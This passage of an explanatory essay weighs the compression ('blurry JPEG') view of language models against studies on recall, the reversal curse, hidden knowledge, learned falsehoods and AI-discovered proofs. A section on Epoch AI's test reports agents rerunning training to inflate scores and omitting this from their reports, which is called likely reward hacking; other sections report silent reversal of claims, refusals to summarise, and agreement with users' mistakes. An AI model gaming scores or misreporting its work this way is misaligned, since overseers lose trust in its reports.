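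Strict grading can also make stored facts look lost. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 questions that a model answered correctly before further training but incorrectly afterwards, according to an exact-match test. In 77.3 per cent of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. When shown four example answers, the model answered 90 per cent of the 300 questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues reduce this problem by using a language model as the grader and leaving out partly right answers.

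### Popular and rare facts

Models make more errors about rare facts, which is one of the main predictions of the compression account. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages to find out where those errors come from.

Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. It therefore directly recalled about 84 per cent of all the popular facts and 60 per cent of all the rare ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. If it had stored the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points.

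Rarity affected storage much more in the three smallest Gemma models. A higher error rate on rare facts is therefore weak evidence of lost detail unless someone also tests whether the model has stored those facts.

### The reversal curse

A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse in 2023.

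A model can fail to recall a fact in the reverse direction because of how it learns. When a training sentence mentions the band Oasis before the Boardwalk club, the model learns to predict the club from the band. It does not have to predict the band from the club there, so the sentence does not directly reinforce that link. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical result that, in a simplified one-layer model, training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the one from B to A.

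Twelve of the 13 models in the Google study recalled fewer facts when asked reverse questions than when asked direct ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, nine models found the reverse questions easier than the direct ones, and the other four found them about equally hard. Calderon and Yona (2026) therefore call the reversal curse a recall problem in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, their summary of the study.

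One likely reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice question includes the name Oasis, so the model can check that option using the link it learned from Oasis to the Boardwalk. An open question gives only the club, so the model would have to search through all the bands it has stored. Similarly, it is easy to check a person's number in a printed telephone directory, but finding the owner of a number means searching entry by entry.

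If this explanation is right, recognising Oasis does not prove that the weights contain a separate link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. They trained models on invented facts, showing most in both orders but some in only one. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the missing direction was close to zero. Two other training methods sometimes hid the first name and made the model predict it. These methods reached 45 and 86 per cent accuracy on facts about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never required the model to predict the first name.

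A model that has seen a fact in only one order may therefore lack the reverse entry. Real text often states the same fact in both orders, which may be why GPT-5 did fairly well on reverse questions. In controlled experiments reported in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), showing both orders during training nearly removed the difference in performance between them. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reverse questions from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data, so the curse isn't a fixed limit of next-token models.

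Even without a reverse entry, the weights still connect Oasis to the Boardwalk. A program could recover the answer by asking the model where each band played its first gig. The compression account is about how much information the weights keep, so it doesn't predict that a model would use the same information in one direction but not the other.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

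Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models right more consistently if they had been trained to do it, which would not happen if thinking helped simply by making a model try more varied answers and occasionally hit the right one. When the team instead prompted most of the Gemma models to reason step by step, those models were more likely to get at least one attempt right but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

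In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues investigated why thinking helps language models answer questions that need no reasoning. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. The filler contains no facts, so the improvement must have come largely from the extra computation. More filler helped only up to a point, and on the first set the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

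Real thinking helped more than filler because it also brought up related facts. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit. For the Oasis question, a model might first recall that the band came from Manchester, which makes the name of a Manchester club easier to produce. However, false facts in the thinking made a false final answer more likely.

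Models don't necessarily use thinking well to recall stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning could improve their recall.

### Right answers that a model does not produce

Other researchers have looked for stored facts in a model's probabilities and internal activity. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured the probability models gave to the correct answer as they began to respond. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 50 per cent to first tokens that could begin one of the cathedral's accepted names, including 24 per cent to "Saint", 13 to "C" and 12 to "St". The token "Mos", which began a wrong answer, had 31 per cent. Always picking the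 most likely token therefore produced the wrong answer, although the correct one had more probability in total.

In nine Qwen and Llama assistants, between 16 and 47 per cent of wrong answers were cases where the model gave at least 20 per cent probability to the first token of an accepted answer. The share rose with model size. However, in about four-fifths of these cases, the model began with an accepted token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" is poor evidence that the model had stored "Adam Smith". Cases where the model chose a different first token are better evidence, but they made up only 3 to 10 per cent of all wrong answers.

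Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a model's internal activity could be used to identify correct answers that the model rarely or never gave. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing.

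They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right-and-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer or of judging it true. Another came from a simple classifier that they trained on the model's internal activity, using separate questions. Measured knowledge was on average 40 per cent higher with the classifier than with the best output-based score. The difference was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma 2 and 14 per cent for Llama 3.

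One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. The model never generated the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first and put both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it once. This is strong evidence that a model can store information and still give it a low output probability. But ranking an answer first on a limited list takes less information than producing it. Picking one name from 100 takes 6.6 bits, while picking a spouse from 10 million people takes about 23. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a similar preference in small models that could rarely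 produce the answer. They chose the correct answer over a random alternative at least 50 per cent of the time in every category, though 50 per cent is chance level.

Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues had the classifier choose among the answers a model had generated, average accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have risen to 32 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the choices.

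In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained similar classifiers to detect errors. The signal was strongest at the tokens containing the answer, such as a name within a longer sentence. They also used a classifier to choose the best of 30 generated answers. Detecting an error is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model can represent its uncertainty without storing the correct answer.

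### How much the passage gives away

Defenders of the compression account can object to the Google study's storage test, because a 100-word passage also supplies information. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally plausible answers, so picking the right one takes 10 bits. If the passage includes a city, a decade and a type of venue, it might leave only 16 plausible answers, so a model would need only 4 bits to choose correctly. A model that had kept 6 useful bits about the fact would pass the storage test but fail the question without the passage. Its memory of the fact would be incomplete, as lossy compression predicts. Wang and colleagues describe errors on facts seen in training in similar terms, as "a failure of recall under compression".

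Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting answers that were easy to guess from the passage. Gemma 3 1B passed the storage test for only 14 per cent of the facts, so a weak model could rarely guess the answer from the passage. A strong model might guess more answers from the same clues. A stricter check would measure how often models complete passages from articles published after their training, much as Cooper and colleagues tested models on new books.

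In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer. When the answer was two or more tokens long, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors made by 16 open models. A random first token lowered accuracy. But even one token can give the answer away. If the question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, a "P" is enough to suggest Paris.

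To separate stored knowledge from the information in the hint, researchers paired questions of the same type and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's top choices, and compared correct and incorrect tokens that had about the same probability under the model. If the hint were the only source of information, a model would continue both tokens with equal confidence. Four models continued the correct one more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance.

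The models therefore held some information about the correct answers, but this test doesn't show that they held much. On its own, a choice between two options that is right two-thirds of the time conveys less than a tenth of a bit. The models were also poor at finding the right start themselves. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare 36 possible first characters, accuracy improved only slightly, because the model's confidence was usually higher for its original wrong start.

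Thinking provides a better answer to the objection, because it adds no information from outside the model and the questions stay the same. If thinking lets a model answer all four questions about a fact reliably, the weights must have held enough information to answer them, either as the fact itself or as related facts from which the model could work it out. GPT-5 recalled 21.5 per cent of the facts only with thinking. Without thinking, it failed to recall about 38 per cent, so more than half of those failures were not caused by missing information.

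GPT-5 could complete the other 12.2 per cent from the passage but could not recall them even with thinking. How to interpret these cases is open to dispute. The model may have stored the whole fact but be unable to recall it, or it may have stored only part of the fact, with the passage supplying the rest.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

The finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store nearly all the tested facts also depends on which facts were chosen. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could test small models as well. The facts came from Wikipedia, which is a major source of training text and which other websites often copy. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia. Much larger models could therefore store nearly all of the tested facts and still have limited capacity.

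Even the least-viewed fifth of the pages in the study are Wikipedia articles, whereas Edda Lorne's birthday appears in only one sentence on the whole web. Larger models answered more of Bojie Li's questions about obscure facts, which suggests that storage still limits knowledge of such facts. The study also warns that its findings may not apply to other collections of text. The results show that when a large model gets a fact in Wikipedia wrong, the cause is often a failure of recall, but they cannot show how often this is true for facts about a court case or a minor scientific paper.

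### An archive with a faulty index

An archive may hold a poster for the first Oasis gig, at the Boardwalk, but index it only under the band's name. A visitor who asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk may then get the wrong answer, even though the poster is intact. A detailed description of the poster or more time to search would help the archivist find it, but a sharper copy would not.

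In a language model, however, the same weights hold both the documents and the index, meaning the facts and the links that lead to them. The experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that a link in the reverse direction must be stored separately. A model with limited capacity might therefore keep a fact but lose some of the links to it.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving recall. In their table, however, the share of stored facts that the Gemma models directly recalled rose from 6 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 24 per cent at 4 billion, 37 per cent at 12 billion and 47 per cent at 27 billion. Greater capacity may therefore improve both storage and recall, although the larger models may also have been trained differently.

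GPT-5 recovered over a fifth of the facts in the study by thinking, with no change to its weights, so not every wrong answer is evidence of lost detail. Defenders of the compression account can still argue that limited capacity causes some recall failures and remains the main reason small models lack facts.

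## Errors and abilities that lost detail does not predict

When a model fails to recall a stored fact, defenders of the compression account can blame a weak or missing link in the weights. That explanation is harder to defend when the model has the information it needs, as when it misreports a document in its prompt or miscounts the letters of a word it can spell. Models have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which a degraded copy of existing text should not be able to do.

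### Misreporting a document in the prompt

A summary should report what a document claims, even if the claim is false. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still report a claim accurately when it conflicts with what they have learned. The study used 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Both documents in a pair followed the same template, but one made a claim that models generally accept and the other a conflicting claim. A second language model judged the summaries. It passed any summary that reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer, and failed those that hedged the claim, added unrequested corrections or refused the task.

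Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99 per cent of the acceptable claims as written but only 66.7 per cent of the conflicting ones. On sensitive subjects such as health and social bias, its most common failure was refusing to write a summary. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, more often reversed the claim without saying so. An example would be reporting that a document called a treatment safe when it had called it dangerous.

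The researchers had copies of Tulu 3 from several stages of post-training. After training on example responses, the model reported 90.9 per cent of the conflicting claims on sensitive subjects as written and silently reversed 6.2 per cent. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one marked as better. After this stage, the model reported only 36.3 per cent as written and reversed 46.9 per cent.

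Preference training multiplied the reversals by more than seven, although it did not make the documents any harder to read. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs marked accurate summaries of harmful claims as the worse responses. Lossy compression could still explain part of the result. If a model also loses details when it compresses its prompt, and fills the gaps with whatever is most likely, it would distort surprising claims more than expected ones. But explaining the increase after preference training would also require a theory of which statements post-training rewards.

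Models also misreport text on less sensitive subjects. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) examines small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied passage. Their reasoning and answers sometimes contradict the passage or go beyond it. This happens more often in the reasoning than in the answers, so a model can reach a correct answer through steps the passage does not support.

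### Falsehoods that models learn accurately

Some false answers are accurate copies of false text. Researchers from Oxford and OpenAI released TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure such errors. *TriEval* (2026) describes the test as 817 questions based on common misconceptions. In the original experiments, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of memory caused the errors.

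In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on documents containing false facts. When asked directly about those facts, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. The training affected their decisions much less. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they chose the false answer 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents.

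They also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models lost the posts' inflated number of arrests but still produced the claim that people had been arrested for arson. These models kept the gist and lost the detail, as the compression account predicts, but the misleading part was in the gist. In another version the number stayed at 24 throughout training, and the misleading wording was enough to produce the claim.

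The compression account can cover learned falsehoods with the added assumption that the training text may be wrong. A perfect copy of the web would repeat its misconceptions, so storing more detail would not remove them. Kalai and colleagues also expect more errors when the training text contains mistakes, though their theorem implies errors even when the text is flawless.

Models don't repeat every falsehood that is common on the web. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models are less likely than people to accept claims such as that handwriting reveals personality. The web contains both the myths and their refutations, so something in training must favour the refutations.

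Compression itself might do this. If errors are random, a model has to store each one separately, whereas one correct rule covers many problems. A consistent false rule takes up no more space than the correct one, so compression would not favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one false solution. The table shows the probability the models gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total probability they gave to all the solutions the problem-generating program could have written. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent.

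| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured correct solutions when the errors were random but not when they followed a consistent rule. The smaller models scored low on random errors partly because they gave probability to false solutions that never appeared in training. In further tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55 per cent, but it fell to 43 per cent when the models could learn which error went with which problem.

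This pattern fits the compression idea, but the results of a more direct test did not. If models resist false rules because the rules take up space, they should resist long rules more than short ones. Krestnikov varied the length of a false rule by giving it 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The correct solution's share in the largest model was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent, so it did not rise with the length of the rule. A second test, which varied the number of false rules, similarly failed to support the idea. Krestnikov concludes that compression inspired the experiments but that they did not show it to be the mechanism.

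### Agreeing with a user's mistake

A model may identify a claim as false when asked to check it, yet accept the same claim when a user mentions it in passing. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measures this difference by counting phrases that directly or indirectly challenge a false claim. Models challenged false claims less often when users were looking for information than when they asked for verification. The difference appeared in several languages and was smaller for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models than for others. When models did correct a user, they often mixed the correction with agreement, which made the correction easy to miss.

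The weights are the same in both situations, so a missing fact cannot explain the difference. The model may fail to recall the relevant fact when the question is about something else, because only a request to check the claim directs it to that fact. But the models were also less likely to challenge a claim attributed to a textbook than one attributed to a friend. Some deference to textbooks is reasonable if a model is unsure, but it becomes an error when the model could have identified the claim as false.

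The compression account does not explain how the user's apparent beliefs or the authority of a source could affect a model's answer. It would need to add that the answer depends on the kind of reply that usually follows a message like the user's, or on the kind that people rated highly in post-training.

### Slips in counting and reasoning

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. The question contains everything needed to answer it, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got it right by spelling out the word and checking each letter.

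A language model reads tokens, so it may receive the word DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. Splitting text into tokens hides the letters without discarding them, since the tokens can be turned back into the exact text. To count letters, the model must have learned how each token is spelled. If it answers immediately, it has to recover the spelling and count within the computation for a single token. Writing out the letters first lets it handle them one at a time. The compression account would need to add a limit on computation per token, which is separate from any limit on storage.

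Errors can also enter at any step of long reasoning. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) measured how many of the claims in a model's chemical reasoning were fabricated, and followed one family of models through training.

| Stage of training | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7% |
| After training on example responses | 22.1% |
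| After reinforcement learning on the final answer only | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that also checked the claims | 4.3% |

Training on examples may have taught the model some chemistry, which would fit the compression account. The last step is harder to explain that way. Rewarding correct answers did not make the reasoning more accurate, but rewarding accurate claims reduced fabrications by about four-fifths, while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model may have learned more chemistry at that stage too, but its performance on the tasks had already levelled off. Across five models, a common measure of uncertainty also did not show which models fabricated more, so these errors did not simply follow from a lack of confidence.

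### Research reports that oversell their results

The research group Epoch AI found a kind of misleading statement that lost detail explains even less well. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents had to invent a new technique for post-training language models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

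Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models nevertheless reported better scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. This raises the reported score by chance alone. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the technique does nothing.

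The agents' working notes show that they had the relevant information. Both agents acknowledged there that the reruns would falsely inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described the techniques at length without making clear that the techniques did little or drew on existing work.

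Owen and Bye say that the reports were not directly untrue, so they are not strictly fabrications. The reports are misleading because they omit facts that were in the agents' own records. Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, but they leave open how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, the compression account would have to add an incentive to explain the behaviour, much like the grading that rewards guessing.

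A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding the human technique, which its training data probably included. The model had kept this detail and used it, but its report did not name the technique or give its source.

### An algorithm that nobody had written

Language models can produce correct results that are missing from their training text, which they could not do if their output were only a degraded copy of that text. In October 2026, for example, models from two companies separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers.

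The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each involving three variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, or about a billion for 30 variables. Some methods are faster than trying every choice, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would at least double the time.

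OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced an algorithm that breaks this limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it is

2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. The algorithm also counts the solutions and works for conditions with any fixed number of variables. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, establishes a slightly weaker bound on the running time that still refutes the hypothesis. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then posted simpler proofs.

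Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, also checked in Lean. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or roughly ten million words at three-quarters of a word per token. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. But the result is still new. Researchers had based many other results about hard problems on the hypothesis, so a lossy copy of their papers would have contained the hypothesis and its consequences, not an algorithm that refutes it.

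Earlier that month, OpenAI had also released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). The manuscripts include a computer-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. The AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given.

Lance Fortnow, who had compared language models to frozen juice concentrate, wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026), he admits he did not imagine that AI models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

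Defenders of the comparison could reply that the new proofs recombine old ideas and so are a kind of interpolation, which is how Chiang described the sock story. Some evidence supports this. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known mathematical problem in May 2026, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that the model used known tools, but that their use in that area seemed to be new.

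However, most human mathematics also combines known tools. If interpolation includes any valid argument built from existing ideas, the comparison to a blurry JPEG no longer predicts that models will fail to produce new results. A proof also has to be correct at every step, whereas an image decoder that averages neighbouring pixels doesn't check its result. The 14 million tokens of working suggest that much of the result came from computation after training, so the weights did not need to contain the proof in any form.

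### Why a short description needs rules

A better reply, from compression theory, is that compressing data well can require discovering the rules that produced it. Chiang made this point himself in his essay, where he wrote that the best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic examples would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program.

A rule can take up far less space than the answers it produces. Suppose a text contains a million sums of two random four-digit numbers, such as "4,318 + 2,507 = 6,825". The numbers being added are random, so nothing can shorten them. Without a rule for addition, the answers take about 14 bits each, or 14 million bits in total. A program that adds takes up perhaps a few thousand bits, and the answers then need almost no additional bits. The program also gives the right answers to the 80 million possible sums that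 aren't in the text.

The ability to handle new cases therefore follows from the shortest description, without a separate goal of going beyond the text. A JPEG encoder gains no comparable ability. Compression theory can also explain why a model might learn to add but lose Edda Lorne's birthday, since no rule can shorten arbitrary facts.

The theory describes the best possible compressor, which training may not find. Chiang noted that GPT-3 at the time answered most sums with large numbers incorrectly, so it had not learned the rules of arithmetic from the examples on the web. A short description can also be false, because text that follows a consistent false rule compresses as well as true text.

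### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize is based on the idea that good compression requires intelligence. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Language Modeling is Compression*, has offered money since 2006 to anyone who can compress a sample of Wikipedia into less space than the previous winner. The sample is now one gigabyte, the same amount of Wikipedia text that the paper used in its tests.

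The size of the decompression program counts towards an entry's total size. Large language models are therefore useless for the contest, because the weights of the largest Chinchilla model alone are 140 times the size of the sample. The prize rewards small programs that learn quickly from a limited amount of text, while commercial developers train very large models on much more text.

Every entry has to reproduce each character of the sample, including the arbitrary facts, so the prize does not reward losing detail.

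### Compression rates and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the idea on 31 public language models from many developers. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent text, and compared this with its scores on 12 tests of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. They used web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for programming, and mathematical papers for mathematics, with roughly 100 million characters or more for each area. They chose the newest material available from late 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had already trained on it.

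Models that used fewer bits per character had higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The relationship also held for individual tests, with a correlation of −0.95 for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and −0.88 for HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue.

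The correlation between compression and test scores was much weaker when the text did not suit the test, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of program code. A single compression rate is therefore not a measure of general intelligence. The researchers also excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the mathematics calculation, because those models seemed to have trained on some of the test questions and scored higher than their compression predicted.

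The correlation may have a common cause, since larger models with better training data tend to do well on both. The scores also don't measure how often a model fabricates.

Conklin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between benchmark scores and what models' activations revealed about the upcoming text. This appears to conflict with the finding by Huang and colleagues but does not refute it, because Conklin and colleagues estimated the information in the activations, not the number of bits needed to encode new text. The two results suggest that the apparent link between prediction and ability depends heavily on what researchers measure.

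### Training that rewards success

Huang and colleagues studied only pretrained models without further training because, in their view, models trained further are no longer general-purpose text compressors. Their result therefore provides little evidence about assistants or the latest reasoning models, which developers also train with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing a task rather than for describing text in fewer bits.

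Training a model to answer more accurately can make it worse at compressing the web. Suppose that 70 per cent of the web pages that answer a certain question give a popular wrong answer and 30 per cent give the right one. The shortest code for those answers assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and takes an average of 0.88 bits per answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the right answer might lead the model to give it 99 per cent of the time. Encoding the answers on the same pages with the model's new probabilities would then take an average of 4.66 bits each, more than five times as many.

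Compression theorists could treat successful solutions as new data and say that the model learns a short description of them. This may explain well how it learns general methods from many tasks. But the model is then no longer compressing a body of human writing, and it may have produced much of the new data while searching for solutions that earned a reward. Chiang's comparison, in which a fixed copy of the web loses detail, does not describe that process.

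Reinforcement learning doesn't make a model truthful in general either. In the chemistry experiment, rewarding only the final answer left the share of fabricated claims almost unchanged. Training with a reward can therefore produce abilities that go beyond the training text while leaving errors in anything that doesn't affect the reward.

For the same reason, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives only limited support to the compression reply. A model might have learned general methods of proof because they shorten descriptions of mathematical text, or because reinforcement learning rewarded successful proofs. Anthropic describes its system only as an internal research model, so outsiders cannot tell how much each kind of training contributed.

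### A simulator of characters and situations

Some critics of the blurry JPEG comparison prefer to think of a language model as a simulator, an idea the pseudonymous writer Janus had proposed in the essay "Simulators". Other writers took it up in reply to Chiang in 2023. On this view, a prompt sets up a situation, and the model continues it the way text about that situation probably would. The characters in the text are distinct from the model and last only as long as the text continues. Post-training has made one such character, the helpful assistant, ChatGPT's default.

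Supporters argue that the way a system was trained is a poor description of what it does. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but we can infer little from this about what two people are discussing over lunch. Similarly, a model trained to predict text might do so by representing the people and events the text describes.

The simulator comparison explains why models make some false statements confidently, without referring to memory. A biographer normally knows the subject's date of birth, so a convincing biography of Edda Lorne will include one. If the weights do not hold the real date, an invented date fits the biography better than a blank. The compression account needs an additional theory, such as Guo and Li's, to explain why lost details do not leave visible gaps in the text.

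The idea that models imitate many kinds of writers also gives a simple explanation of why they repeat misconceptions and agree with users. A model that can write as an astronomer can also write as someone who believes in astrology, and a question phrased in a believer's terms may call for a believer's answer. Many conversations in the training text contain polite agreement, particularly when someone has just cited a textbook. The overstated research reports resemble the many real papers that emphasise what worked, although rewarding models for high scores would explain the overstatement at least as well.

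The comparison to simulated characters is worse at predicting which facts a model will get wrong. Pan and colleagues found that larger models could answer questions about rarer facts, although the characters had not changed. A simulated expert should also be able to answer the question about Oasis and the Boardwalk in both directions.

Counting errors are also hard to explain by the character being simulated, since almost any character who can write would find one D in DEEPSEEK. These errors come from the simulator's own computation. Tulu 3's silent reversals are an intermediate case. Post-training may have produced a character that avoids repeating harmful claims, but such a character could have refused or added a warning, as other models did.

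A more general weakness is that nearly any answer would suit some character, so the comparison is hard to refute unless someone specifies the character in advance. Researchers can test it by changing only the described speaker and measuring whether the errors change. Supporters reported in 2023 that a model asked to write as an algebra teacher could solve word problems that it failed as the default assistant. Such a result would show that the model had the ability but did not use it in its default role. It would not show that every wrong answer results from the role, because a model writing as the world's leading expert on Edda Lorne still can't give Lorne's birthday if its weights do not contain it.

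The simulator and compression comparisons can both be true. Compression describes the compact record a model needs of how biographies, conversations and proofs usually go, and simulation describes how it uses that record to write new ones. Neither comparison fully explains the new mathematics. A simulated mathematician could write text that only looks like a proof, just as a simulated biographer writes a plausible birthday, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.
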